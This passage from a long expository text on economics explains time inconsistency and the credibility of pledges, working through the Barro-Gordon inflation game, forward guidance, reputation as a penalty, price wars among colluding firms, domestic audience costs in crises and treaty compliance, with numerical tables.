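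The government in this model cares only about its citizens, who are all alike. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, considers this the surprising part of Kydland and Prescott's finding, since we expect trouble from a greedy despot or a society with conflicting goals.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, building on a flood plain, differs slightly because the government is tempted to abandon its announced policy only if people doubt it. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them with dams and levees. If it announced that it would never do so and everyone believed it, nobody would build and it would never face the choice. But people expect the army's engineers to protect a large settlement, so they build one, and the engineers then build the dams and levees.

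### The inflation game

The best-known case of time inconsistency is monetary policy. Workers and employers agree on wages, and savers buy bonds, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, employment rises for a while and the government's debt loses some of its real value. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) gives figures for 1981. The American public debt was about $1 trillion, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth around $10 billion to the government. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, brought in about $8 billion that year by creating money.

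Barro and Gordon put the policymaker's problem in one line. It chooses inflation, π, to minimise

(*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where πᵉ is the inflation that the public expected. The first term is the harm done by inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of a surprise, and *b* is the value of each point of it. The benefit exists because taxes and unemployment insurance already leave people working less than would be best for society, so it doesn't depend on the policymaker having odd tastes.

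By the time the policymaker acts, the public's expectations are fixed. An extra point of inflation does harm of *a*π and brings a benefit of *b*, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. This rate does not depend on what the public expects. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the policymaker chooses 4 per cent.

| Inflation the public expects | Inflation the policymaker delivers | Cost |
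|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

Suppose the policymaker promises zero inflation. If the public believes the promise, the policymaker's loss is 0 from keeping it and −8 from breaking it. The temptation to break it is therefore 8, or *b*²/(2*a*) in general, and no penalty offsets it. The public can work this out, so it expects 4 per cent inflation. The policymaker then delivers 4 per cent, as expected, and the loss is 8. Since Barro and Gordon's policymaker shares the preferences of a typical citizen, everyone is worse off than if the promise had been kept. In Kydland and Prescott's version, too, inflation is higher and unemployment is no lower.

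The last row of the table shows why a policymaker doesn't solve the problem by keeping its word when the public doesn't believe it. If people have agreed wages expecting 4 per cent inflation and get zero, the loss is 16, the worst result in the table. The temptation is again 8, so the policymaker gains by inflating whether or not the public believes the announcement.

The promise of zero inflation therefore fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, as Susan's promise of high effort did. The policymaker would break the promise if the public believed it. The policymaker also wants the public to believe it regardless of what it plans to do, because each point off expected inflation is worth 4 to the policymaker.

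A more modest promise is easier to keep. If the policymaker promises a rate *r* and the public believes it, the temptation to break the promise is (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − *r*)². With the same numbers, the temptation is 8 for a promise of zero, 2 for a promise of 2 per cent, and zero for a promise of 4 per cent, which is what the policymaker would have delivered anyway. A penalty of 2 would therefore be enough to sustain a promise of 2 per cent, which would lower the loss from inflation from 8 to 2. Barro and Gordon repeated the game to see whether damage to the policymaker's reputation could serve as such a penalty.

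### Events that nobody can date

The value of *b* can change. Barro and Gordon mention a supply shock that raises unemployment and a sharp rise in government spending, such as during a war. Either makes surprise inflation more attractive.

Suppose the policymaker faces a penalty of 10 for breaking its promise of zero inflation. While *b* is 4, the penalty is enough to deter it, because the temptation is only 8. Then a war doubles *b* to 8. The policymaker's preferred inflation rate also doubles, but the temptation quadruples to 32 because it depends on the square of *b*. The policymaker accepts the penalty and sets inflation at 8 per cent. If the public had not considered this possibility, everyone who lent money expecting stable prices loses about 8 per cent of the loan's real value.

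Suppose the public knows that such a war comes in one year out of ten, but must form its expectations before learning whether this is the year. It expects average inflation of 0.8 per cent. In the other nine years, the policymaker keeps its promise but still suffers a loss of 3.2, because people expected 0.8 per cent and got zero. The risk of war therefore weakens the pledge even in years without one. To avoid that loss, the policymaker would need to face a penalty large enough to make it keep its promise in a war year too, and the public would have to know about the penalty.

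### Changed preferences and new decision-makers

Strotz's planner, like many people, gives less weight to satisfactions that are further in the future. He later abandons his own plan because the weights don't fall at a constant rate.

Suppose a man gives spending now a weight of 1, spending next year 0.6 and spending the year after that 0.5. He can spend 100 next year or 130 the year after. Today the 100 is worth 60 to him and the 130 is worth 65, so he resolves to wait. When next year comes, the 100 is worth 100 and the 130, still a year away, is worth only 78, so he spends the 100. If his weights had been 1, 0.8 and 0.64, he would have preferred to wait both times. Strotz proved that people are certain to confirm their earlier plans only if their weights fall at a constant rate, as these do.

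The man may well know this about himself, and so may his friends, in which case nobody relies on his resolution. Strotz used "spendthrift" for someone who doesn't notice the pattern and keeps making plans he will abandon.

Chari distinguishes Strotz's problem from the inflation game, although economists often equate them and both involve a planner who later wants to abandon the plan. Strotz's planner has new tastes each year, and a single person whose tastes stayed the same would stick to the original plan. In the later literature, tastes don't change, and the problem arises because there is more than one decision-maker. A policymaker who breaks a promise to keep inflation low still agrees that keeping it would have been better for everyone, whereas Strotz's planner no longer thinks the original plan is best.

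Strotz regarded a person over time as an endless series of individuals, like a family of brothers who share an estate. The eldest alone divides each year's income, according to how much he cares about each brother. Every year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with different favourites. The current head can set up a trust that his successors can't undo, or he can give his favourites extra now, knowing they will soon be out of favour. He gains little by just announcing how the family should divide the money after his death.

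Governments have successors too. Kydland and Prescott note that a new administration with different views on inflation and unemployment changes people's expectations immediately, before it adopts any policy. In the inflation game without penalties, if a party whose *b* is 8 replaces one whose *b* is 4, expected inflation rises from 4 to 8 per cent as soon as the election result is certain. A saver who buys a ten-year bond two years before an election must therefore consider both parties. Even a sincere government can vouch only for the first two years, and a penalty that falls on its members personally won't restrain their successors.

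### Forecasts and promises

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero and had little room to cut further, so it began to talk more specifically about future rates. Its rate-setting committee said in December 2008 that rates would probably stay exceptionally low "for some time", and in March 2009 it changed this to "an extended period". In August 2011 the committee gave a date, mid-2013, and in January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014.

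*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways people could understand "late 2014". It could be a forecast, meaning that the committee expected a weak economy and was describing what it would normally do in one. Or it could be a promise to keep rates at zero even after the economy had recovered enough for the committee to want to raise them. The paper calls such forecasts *Delphic*, after the Greek oracle, and such promises *Odyssean*, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast.

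Suppose a central bank has said that interest rates will stay low, and the economy recovers early. If the guidance was Delphic, meaning only a forecast, the bank can raise rates without breaking its word, because the conditions it forecast didn't come about. If the guidance was Odyssean, meaning a commitment, raising rates breaks it. Similarly, a supplier makes a forecast if it says it doesn't expect to raise its price this year, and a commitment if it says it won't do so even if the price of copper doubles.

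A forecast of low rates is bad news because it implies that the central bank expects a long slump, while a promise of low rates is good news because it leads businesses and households to expect a boom later and spend more now, when the economy needs it. But by the time the promise falls due, that spending has already happened, and breaking the promise can't undo it. Campbell and colleagues note that the public, too, will then prefer the central bank to deal with present conditions and ignore the promise. The supplier's customers would at least complain about a price rise, but here nobody still wants the central bank to keep its promise. Since nothing binds the bank, it has to rely on its reputation.

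To find out how people had read the committee's earlier statements, Campbell and colleagues looked at forecasts by professional economists between February 1994 and June 2007. When a statement unexpectedly pointed to higher future rates, the economists forecast lower unemployment and higher inflation. They would have done the reverse if they had taken the statement purely as a change in policy. They apparently concluded that the committee knew something encouraging about the economy, so the statements were at least partly Delphic. The results for the crisis years were similar but too imprecise to be conclusive.

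Evidence of Odyssean guidance is harder to find. From 1996 to 2007, market expectations of interest rates a year ahead rarely strayed far from a simple rule, and the gap had a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points. Campbell and colleagues note that this looks exactly like the result of a commitment but need not be one. A central bank that predictably follows its own preferences produces the same record until those preferences conflict with its promises.

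Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review* generally welcomes Delphic guidance but recommends Odyssean guidance only when there is no alternative.

### What the announcement itself adds

In *Forward Guidance*, Bassetto (2019) asked what a central bank gains by announcing its policy if the announcement doesn't restrict what it can do later. In his model, the bank can send a message each period, households then form their expectations, and the bank sets inflation. As in Barro and Gordon's game, the bank is tempted to stimulate the economy with surprise inflation. If the bank knows nothing that households don't, being able to send messages doesn't change the set of payoffs it can get in equilibrium.

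In the first half of his proof, he takes any equilibrium of the game without messages and then lets the bank send messages. The new game always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the bank sends the same message whatever happens and households ignore it. Everything else continues as before, so the bank can still get any payoff it could get without messages.

In the second half, Bassetto takes any equilibrium in which the bank sends messages and removes the messages. Households already know everything the bank knows, so they learn nothing about the economy from a message. If they can predict the message, they can act as they would have after hearing it. The case is harder when the bank picks its message at random, because households then need to hear it to know which plan to follow. Bassetto replaces the message with a public random signal, such as a published lottery number, that selects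 each plan with the same probability as before. The bank and the households then face the same odds about the future, so the same actions remain best for both, and messages add no new payoffs.

Bassetto illustrates the result with a bank whose inflation target is 2 per cent. If the bank gave in to the temptation to inflate and everyone expected this, inflation would be 42 per cent. (He prints 43, but his formula gives 42.) In one equilibrium, the bank announces 2 per cent each period, and households believe it as long as it has always done what it announced. If it ever breaks its word, they expect 42 per cent from then on. In another, the bank announces nothing, and households expect 2 per cent as long as inflation has always been 2 per cent, and 42 per cent otherwise. In both cases, the bank keeps inflation at 2 per cent because it fears that households would otherwise expect 42.

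Announcements still matter in the first of these equilibria, because breaking one triggers the punishment. But households can hold the bank to an unannounced standard just as well, and the bank is no less tempted to break an explicit promise than an implicit one. When the inflation game is played only once, the policymaker delivers 4 per cent inflation in the only equilibrium, and announcements can't create another.

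### When the announcer knows more than the audience

The result changes when the bank has private information. Bassetto shows that messages then make better outcomes possible if the bank cares enough about the future. These messages need not be about policy. If the bank knows more than households about the state of the economy, households learn most when it tells them about the economy. In his main example of this, the best policy is to keep inflation on target whatever the bank has learned, so households would learn nothing from an announcement of the policy.

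When a central bank's private information concerns its own aims or beliefs, a statement about future policy is the natural message, because households care about those aims and beliefs only insofar as they affect what the bank will do. Bassetto interprets the guidance after 2008 partly in this way. Economists disagreed about whether a long period of low rates would help, and central banks could use their statements to show that they believed it would. They still had to rely on their existing credibility to persuade people that they would keep rates low after the main benefit had passed.

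In one example, a central bank's inflation target is 1.5, 1.75 or 2.5 per cent with equal probability, and only the bank knows which. A bank with a target of 1.75 per cent is tempted to claim 1.5 and then surprise everyone. How precisely the bank can announce its target depends on how much it cares about the next period compared with the present one.

| Weight the bank gives to the next period | What it says in the best equilibrium | Average inflation |
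|---|---|---|
| above 0.157 | its exact target | on target |
| 0.154 to 0.157 | its exact target | above target |
| 0.145 to 0.154 | "2.5" or "one of the lower two" | slightly above target |
| below 0.145 | nothing informative | on target down to a weight of 0.125, then above it |

Bassetto chose these numbers for illustration, and a real central bank is presumably far more patient. In the third row the bank, like Sally, can be believed only when it is vague. But the bank will face the same audience again, which Sally won't, and if it gave the future no weight, it couldn't say anything credible in this example.

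In the model, households find out one period later what the bank knew, which makes cheating easy to detect. If they never found out, a bank that had inflated on purpose could always claim that its target had been high that year.

More openness is not always better either. In the same example, allowing messages makes the worst possible equilibrium worse for weights between 0.145 and 0.384, because the bank will put up with a harsher punishment if a better outcome follows. In *What Kind of Transparency?*, Frankel and Kartik (2015) study a version of Barro and Gordon's game in which the public draws conclusions about the bank from its policy. They find that the bank should be open about how its policy affects the economy but need not be open about its objectives, because public uncertainty about its target can partly make up for its inability to commit to that target.

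An announcer may know that its preferences have changed when its audience does not. If it can credibly disclose the change, people can adjust before they rely on the old pledge any further. But it will want to conceal the change if it profits from their mistaken reliance on the pledge.

### Choosing among equilibria

Bassetto's result is compatible with the experiments on the stag hunt. Messages made Charness's players far more likely to hunt stag together, although they contained no private information about the payoffs. But "both stag" was an equilibrium even without the messages, which only helped players reach it. Bassetto acknowledges that his model does not explain how a bank and the public settle on one equilibrium among many.

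In an equilibrium, households already have correct expectations about how the bank will behave. Outside the model, they may need an announcement to form those expectations. In Bassetto's example, households could hold the bank to 3 per cent inflation as easily as to 2, and an announcement can settle which. He argues that the bank often doesn't need one, because everyone already knows that low inflation is desirable, and many central banks have kept inflation low without an explicit target. That seems right for a familiar policy but is less convincing for a new one.

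*Managing Expectations* (Angeletos and Sastry, 2018) drops the assumption that people predict one another correctly. It asks whether a policymaker should announce a path for interest rates or a target for something like unemployment, a choice that matters much more when people have only a limited understanding of how others will behave.

People may not reach a good outcome even when reputation could in theory support it. In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) had people play a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's game in the laboratory and found that reputation was a poor substitute for commitment.

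Bassetto is right that an announcement adds nothing as a commitment, but it may still help people coordinate if there is more than one equilibrium. The inflation game played once has only one, so a promise of zero inflation is useless. The flood plain may have more than one. Suppose levees cost 50 and would save each house from damage of 10. The government won't build them for one house, but will for ten. A family that expects nobody else to build should stay away, and one that expects nine neighbours should join them. If the government announces that it will build no levees, and families take this as a sign that others will stay away, the plain remains empty and the government never has a reason to break its word. But a single developer with ten plots could build on all of them, and the government would then build the levees.

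## Reputation as a penalty, and what a good record proves

Nobody believes a promise of zero inflation in the one-shot inflation game, because nothing happens to the policymaker after it inflates. But most announcers will deal with the same audience again. If an announcer breaks its word and people stop relying on it, it loses whatever it would have gained from their reliance. That loss acts as a penalty, even though no contract specifies it.

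The size of the penalty depends on how much the announcer cares about the future. Economists measure this with a *discount factor*, *q*, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Suppose the audience's trust is worth *v* a period and a breach destroys it for *n* periods. The penalty is then

*P* = *v*(*q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ).

If trust never returns, the sum is *vq*/(1 − *q*), which is 9*v* when *q* is 0.9. The announcer keeps its pledge in any state where the temptation is no larger than this sum.

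The supplier from the first section shows how demanding the condition is. Customers who are certain of its price bring it extra business worth 6 a year, and holding the price in bad years costs it an average of 4 a year, so their certainty is worth a net 2 a year. If the supplier breaks its pledge and loses that certainty for good, it loses 9 × 2 = 18. It would gain 40 by raising the price in a bad year, so it raises it. Customers can work this out, so they never bring the extra business.

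A binding contract would be worth signing as soon as the extra business exceeded 4 a year. For reputation to be enough, the extra business has to be worth about 8.4 a year. The figure is higher because a supplier with only its reputation at stake reconsiders in the bad year, when it can take the 40 immediately and lose the business later. A more patient supplier would need less. If the extra business is worth 6 a year, reputation is enough when *q* is a little above 0.95.

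Reputation also works as a penalty only if the future has no known end. If everyone knows that the supplier will close in five years, it has nothing to lose in the fifth, so customers won't trust it then. It therefore has no trust to protect in the fourth year, or the third, and backward induction removes the penalty from every year. An unknown closing date weakens the penalty less. A 5 per cent chance of closing each year lowers the effective *q* from 0.9 to 0.855, and the penalty falls from nine times the yearly value of trust to about six times.

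### One period of lost trust

Barro and Gordon applied this reasoning to an endlessly repeated version of the inflation game. If inflation in the last period was what the public expected, the public believes the rate the policymaker has announced for this one. If it wasn't, the public expects *b*/*a*, the rate a policymaker chooses when nobody trusts it. After one period of inflation at that rate, the public believes the policymaker's announcements again.

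When people restore their trust after a period of high inflation, they are only forecasting. When everybody expects *b*/*a*, the policymaker can do no better than deliver it, so the forecast comes true. No individual has to give anything up to punish the policymaker, so the punishment is credible, although everyone suffers from the inflation.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, a policymaker that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 instead of zero in the next period. At a *q* of 0.9, that later loss is equivalent to 7.2 today, so the policymaker breaks the promise. The same holds for every *q* below 1, because the gain and the loss are equal and the loss comes later. The threat of losing trust for one period therefore can never sustain zero inflation in this model.

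It can sustain a more modest promise. If the policymaker has promised a rate *r*, the temptation is (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − *r*)², as before. A breach replaces *r* with *b*/*a* in the next period, so the penalty is

*q*(*a*/2)[(*b*/*a*)² − *r*²].

The square bracket equals (*b*/*a* − *r*)(*b*/*a* + *r*). Dividing both sides of the follow-through condition by (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − *r*) leaves *b*/*a* − *r* ≤ *q*(*b*/*a* + *r*), and therefore

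*r* ≥ (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

This is the lowest inflation rate that the policymaker can credibly promise. If *q* is 0.9, it is one-nineteenth of *b*/*a*, the rate without any trust. That is 0.26 per cent when *b*/*a* is 5 per cent, and 0.53 per cent when *b*/*a* is 10 per cent. For a more impatient policymaker, with a *q* of 0.5, the lowest credible rate is much higher, at a third of *b*/*a*.

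| *b*/*a* | Promised inflation | Temptation | Penalty (*q* = 0.9) | Does the policymaker keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 12.50 | 11.25 | no |
| 5% | 0.3% | 11.05 | 11.21 | yes |
| 10% | 0.3% | 47.05 | 44.96 | no |
| 10% | 0.6% | 44.18 | 44.84 | yes |

A promise of 0.3 per cent inflation that has held for years thus fails if the benefit of surprise inflation doubles. It fails only narrowly in the table because the doubling is permanent, so inflation without trust would also be worse from then on. The penalty for breaking the promise therefore grows almost as fast as the temptation to break it.

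If the doubling lasts only one period, as in a short emergency, the penalty is far too small to make the policymaker keep the promise. The temptation is still 47, but the penalty stays at 11.2 because the policymaker expects normal conditions next period. The public would have to withhold its trust for six periods to deter a breach.

In the model, longer punishments are always at least as good as shorter ones. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so its severity does no harm. Barro and Gordon note that an endless punishment looks best, and they compare it to capital punishment. Even two periods of lost trust would sustain zero inflation at a *q* of 0.9.

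This stops being true if inflation depends partly on events outside the policymaker's control. People who can't fully distinguish the effects of those events from the effects of the policymaker's choices will sometimes punish a policymaker that kept its word. A longer punishment deters more but does more harm when it is mistaken, so a limited period of punishment is probably best.

The theory also does not determine which punishment people will actually use. A public that forgives after one period and a public that never forgives can both be in equilibrium, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose between them. An announcer that relies on its reputation is therefore guessing how its audience will react.

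### Temptations that vary while the penalty does not

Businesses that quietly keep their prices high together face another form of the short emergency. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models an industry in which each firm sees the current level of demand before it sets its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period. The others then price at cost from that point on, so no firm makes a profit.

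If *N* firms each earn a profit of Π when they cooperate, a firm that undercuts the others gets almost *N*Π, so its temptation is about (*N* − 1)Π. This temptation grows with demand. The penalty is the future profit that the firm gives up. It is the same in good times and bad, because in the model a boom today doesn't make high demand tomorrow any more or less likely.

Suppose three firms have a *q* of 0.7, and slumps and booms are equally likely. At the monopoly price, each firm would earn 10 in a slump and 30 in a boom, for an average of 20 a period. Losing that forever would cost each firm 46.7, which is less than the temptation of 60 in a boom, so the arrangement would collapse. The firms can save it by charging less in booms, so that each earns only 14. Average profit is then 12, and the penalty and the temptation in a boom are both 28. The temptation in a slump is only 20, so the firms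 can still charge the monopoly price then.

The firms thus hold back from full cooperation just when they would gain most from it. Rotemberg and Saloner show that, with constant costs, the price falls as demand rises beyond a certain point. Punishments never occur, because the firms anticipate the temptation to cheat and settle for less cooperation in advance.

Their result depends on the assumption that booms don't last. If strong demand now meant strong demand for years, the penalty would rise too, as it did when *b* doubled permanently. The evidence is also inconclusive. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the price of cement, which moved against the business cycle. The usual view, though, was that price wars broke out in recessions. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing industries, found little sign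 of price wars in either recessions or booms, but it did find that industries with high profit margins behaved more countercyclically, as the model predicts.

An announcer with a reputation to lose faces the same trade-off as the firms, though their tacit understanding isn't a public pledge. The penalty for breaking a promise depends on the value of future trust, which may hardly change from one month to the next, while the temptation to break it can triple overnight. If the announcer makes the same promise for all circumstances, its reputation has to be valuable enough to keep it honest when the temptation is greatest. Or it can promise less for the circumstances in which it will be most tempted.

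### Plans designed around a reputation

Kostadinov and Roldán (2024), in *Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans*, asked what a government should announce if it knows that only its reputation will hold it to the plan. In their model, the government publishes a path of inflation targets for the years ahead. The public doesn't know whether the government is committed, and will carry out whatever it announced, or free, and will reconsider each quarter. The government's *reputation* is the probability the public assigns to its being committed.

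Inflation in this model equals the rate the government chose plus a random error, so people can't be sure whether a high figure was bad luck or a broken promise. In Barro and Gordon's game, a breach of any size brings the same punishment, so a policymaker that breaks its promise has no reputational reason to keep the breach small. In this model, a small overshoot damages the government's reputation slightly on average, and a larger one damages it more.

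Very low targets lower expected inflation, but they also tempt the government to overshoot by more, so it loses its reputation faster. Kostadinov and Roldán solved the model numerically, using values based on American data. If the government had no credibility, inflation would be about 2 per cent. In one version of the model, a government with almost no reputation does best to announce a target of about 1.6 per cent that falls gradually towards about 0.6. If it could bind itself, it would bring inflation down to practically zero within a year and a half.

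Setting targets that fall over time helps the government keep its word. A fairly high target for this quarter is easy to meet, and the lower targets that come later give the government a reason to protect its reputation until then. The government lowers inflation slowly because people wouldn't trust it to move fast. An outsider might conclude from the plan that inflation is slow to respond to policy, but in the model past inflation doesn't keep current inflation from falling quickly.

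When the random errors are larger, breaches are harder to detect and the government announces less ambitious targets. It does slightly better if, after a miss, the plan moves the next target part of the way towards the actual result. An earlier version, *Credibility Dynamics and Inflation Expectations* (Kostadinov and Roldán, 2021), points out that an extremely patient government could simply announce zero inflation for every period and do almost as well as if it were bound to its plan.

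These figures come from simulations of one model, so the exact values matter less than the kind of pledge the model produces. Kostadinov and Roldán's government promises more than Strotz's consistent planner, which would pledge only what it will still want to do when the time comes. On average, the government falls somewhat short of its promise, and the public allows for this from the start.

### Voters as the audience

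People other than those who relied on a pledge can also punish a breach. A political leader who makes a threat abroad may be more afraid of the reaction at home. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders face a domestic penalty, or *audience cost*, for making a public threat and then backing down. This is in addition to what they lose by conceding the issue, which they would have lost even if they had kept quiet.

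Suppose a leader would lose 20 by giving up a disputed territory and 35 by fighting for it. Before any punishment from voters, she would gain 15 by abandoning a threat to fight. If voters would punish an empty threat by 10, she still backs down, and she ends up 10 worse off than if she had made no threat. If they would punish it by 20, she fights. An opponent who understands this and doesn't want a war will concede, so a leader who faces angrier voters gets a better result.

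*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) summarises the theory that audience costs affect a crisis in two ways. A leader who is willing to risk them shows her resolve, and the risk may also give her a new reason to fight. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage because their leaders answer to voters. He also saw a danger that both sides would commit themselves before either knew how determined the other was, and end up at war.

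Researchers can't easily observe audience costs. If the costs are large, leaders will avoid making threats that they might have to abandon, so voters rarely get the chance to punish them. (The punishments in Barro and Gordon's game are invisible for the same reason.) Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments in opinion surveys. About 1,100 American adults read about a crisis in which one country sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some, chosen at random, read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back by force but did nothing when the invasion continued.

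American troops stayed home in both versions of the scenario, so any systematic difference in opinion had to come from the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among people who had read about the threat. Tomz found this penalty under a wide range of conditions, and it grew with the level of escalation. When people gave their reasons, they tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

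This is good evidence that people dislike empty threats when someone describes one to them, but it doesn't establish that the dislike is strong enough to change what a leader does. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the costs of going to war. In the example above, Tomz measured the 10 or the 20 but not the 15. Trager's own survey experiments measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war, to allow that comparison.

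### Looking for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for the mechanism in crises after 1945 and found very little evidence of it. They concentrated on cases that should have suited the theory, with clear ultimatums or open public debate about national honour, and gave most attention to the Suez crisis, the Iran hostage crisis, the China-India war and the Cuban missile crisis. They could not find a clear example of the most convincing kind of case, in which the public opposed military action, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not going through with it.

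One reason they give is that leaders seldom make threats that commit them, because they want to learn how determined the other side is before deciding. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threats that created a commitment where none had existed. Leaders instead warned of unspecified "grave consequences" or promised to respond at a place of their own choosing. If they had to retreat, they could claim that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they had meant, or that a boycott had fulfilled the threat.

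Voters also seem to care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. They may punish a leader for giving way to a rival whether or not she made a threat. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, for example, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had little room to give way even before his government published its uncompromising correspondence with France, a step that observers thought had locked it in. The British public was already furious about French encroachment on the Nile, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible.

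The opponent also has to understand the mechanism. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological findings that people tend to overestimate how united an adversary is, and to explain its behaviour by its character rather than the pressures on it. An authoritarian ruler may give little thought to how voters would treat a democratic leader who backed down.

Supporters of the theory reply that they wouldn't expect to see punishment. Kenneth Schultz has argued that the higher audience costs are, the less often anyone will observe them, because leaders will avoid incurring them. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders do this but think the argument goes too far. Audience costs can't make a threat credible unless the leader runs some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes abandon threats, so researchers can check whether they are punished. Snyder and Borghard also looked for evidence that doesn't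 require a punishment, such as signs that an opponent had backed down because of the leader's position at home.

The surveys and the case studies may conflict less than they appear to. Tomz's respondents had just read about the broken threat and knew little else about the crisis, whereas a president in a real crisis can offer an explanation. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz used similar surveys and found that audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that made it wise to back down. Ronald Reagan's administration had such an explanation when it dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending fighter aircraft there.

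In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) models citizens who punish a leader for policies they would have rejected if they had known what the leader knew. They can learn about this from the leader and the opposition, who have political motives, or from the media, which may be mistaken or biased. On this view, publicity makes a penalty possible, but the size of the penalty depends on what citizens can learn about whether the leader's retreat was justified.

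Most of this research concerns threats that leaders make during a crisis. Snyder and Borghard deliberately leave out promises and commitments made well in advance, so their findings don't show how voters treat a broken promise on taxes or inflation. The findings do suggest that people who make pledges can often avoid the penalty by wording them loosely, and that audiences should be wary of anyone who does.

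### What a record of kept pledges shows

People often judge a pledge by whether its maker has kept earlier ones. How much they can learn from that record depends on how tempting it was to break the earlier pledges.

Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, considers a policymaker that is either bound to zero inflation or free to choose. The public can't tell which. Let α be the probability that people give to its being bound, and let *p* be the chance that a free policymaker would keep the pledge anyway in the current state. A bound policymaker always keeps it. After seeing a pledge kept, people should revise α to

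α′ = α/(α + (1 − α)*p*).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If even an opportunist would certainly have kept the pledge, *p* is 1 and the probability doesn't change.

| Chance that an opportunist would keep the pledge | Probability of being bound, at the start | After one kept pledge | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 53% | 58% |
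| 50% | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

One pledge kept when breaking it would have been profitable is therefore stronger evidence of reliability than a hundred kept when breaking them would not have been. In ordinary years the supplier would lose 10 by raising its price, so after nine such years of steady prices its customers still don't know what it will do in a tenth year when it could gain 40. If it holds its price that year, they learn a good deal.

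They can draw that conclusion only if they know the year was hard. The supplier's costs may be private, and it has an incentive to exaggerate its sacrifice. Being bound is also usually a matter of degree. A supplier that resists a temptation of 40 has shown that it faces a penalty of about 40 or more, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to a temptation of 500.

In Barro's model, a policymaker who is free to inflate may keep inflation at zero so that people will think it is bound, and then exploit their trust later. Suppose the game lasts 20 periods, everyone knows when it will end, the policymaker discounts the future at 10 per cent a period, and people initially think there is only a 5 per cent chance that it is bound. A free policymaker will then keep inflation at zero for the first 15 periods, after which it will choose at random whether to continue.

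| Periods left after this one | Probability of being bound, given a perfect record | Chance that a free policymaker keeps the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 53% |
| 3 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 46% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 0 | 55% | 0% |

A free policymaker has to be unpredictable at this stage. If people were sure that it would inflate, one period of low inflation would prove to them that the policymaker was bound, so a free one would gain by waiting to inflate. If they were sure that it would keep inflation low, they would learn nothing from low inflation, and their trust would be too weak to be worth preserving.

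A little doubt about whether the policymaker is bound thus solves the problem of the known end date. If everybody knows that the policymaker is not bound, backward induction leaves it with no reputation, but a 5 per cent chance that the policymaker is bound is enough to keep inflation at zero for 15 periods. People are right to expect low inflation during those periods, but they learn nothing from the perfect record about which kind of policymaker they have.

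In the last five periods people do learn, but the chance of a breach stays at 45 per cent because a free policymaker becomes less likely to keep its word as people come to trust it more. This hurts a policymaker that really is bound. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, people expect average inflation of 1.8 per cent and get zero, so the bound policymaker loses 7.2 a period. If nobody trusted it, people would expect 4 per cent and it would lose 16.

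Kostadinov and Roldán reach a related conclusion about governments that are free to depart from their plans. If everyone expects such a government to meet its inflation targets exactly, meeting them is no evidence that it is committed, and its reputation doesn't rise. If people expect it to overshoot and it does, its reputation falls on average. Such a government therefore can't plan to build its reputation by keeping promises, because the public has already taken into account its reasons for keeping them. Its reputation may still rise by luck, if a random error pushes inflation down to the target.

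### Do treaties bind governments or select the willing?

Political scientists have debated what a good record proves in the case of treaties, which are among the most public pledges governments make. Governments keep most of their treaties, and some scholars took this as a sign that cooperation needs little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, objected that many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. A good record of compliance with such a treaty is a record of keeping pledges when it was easy to do so. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishments because they create larger temptations to break them.

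Beth Simmons tested whether a legal commitment affects how governments behave in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Members could delay accepting it indefinitely, so Simmons could compare governments that had accepted it with those that had not, using statistical models to allow for differences in economic and political conditions. She found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, and that governments tended to comply when others in their region did. She attributed this to concern for reputation, and argued that competition for business did more to enforce the promise than pressure from the Fund.

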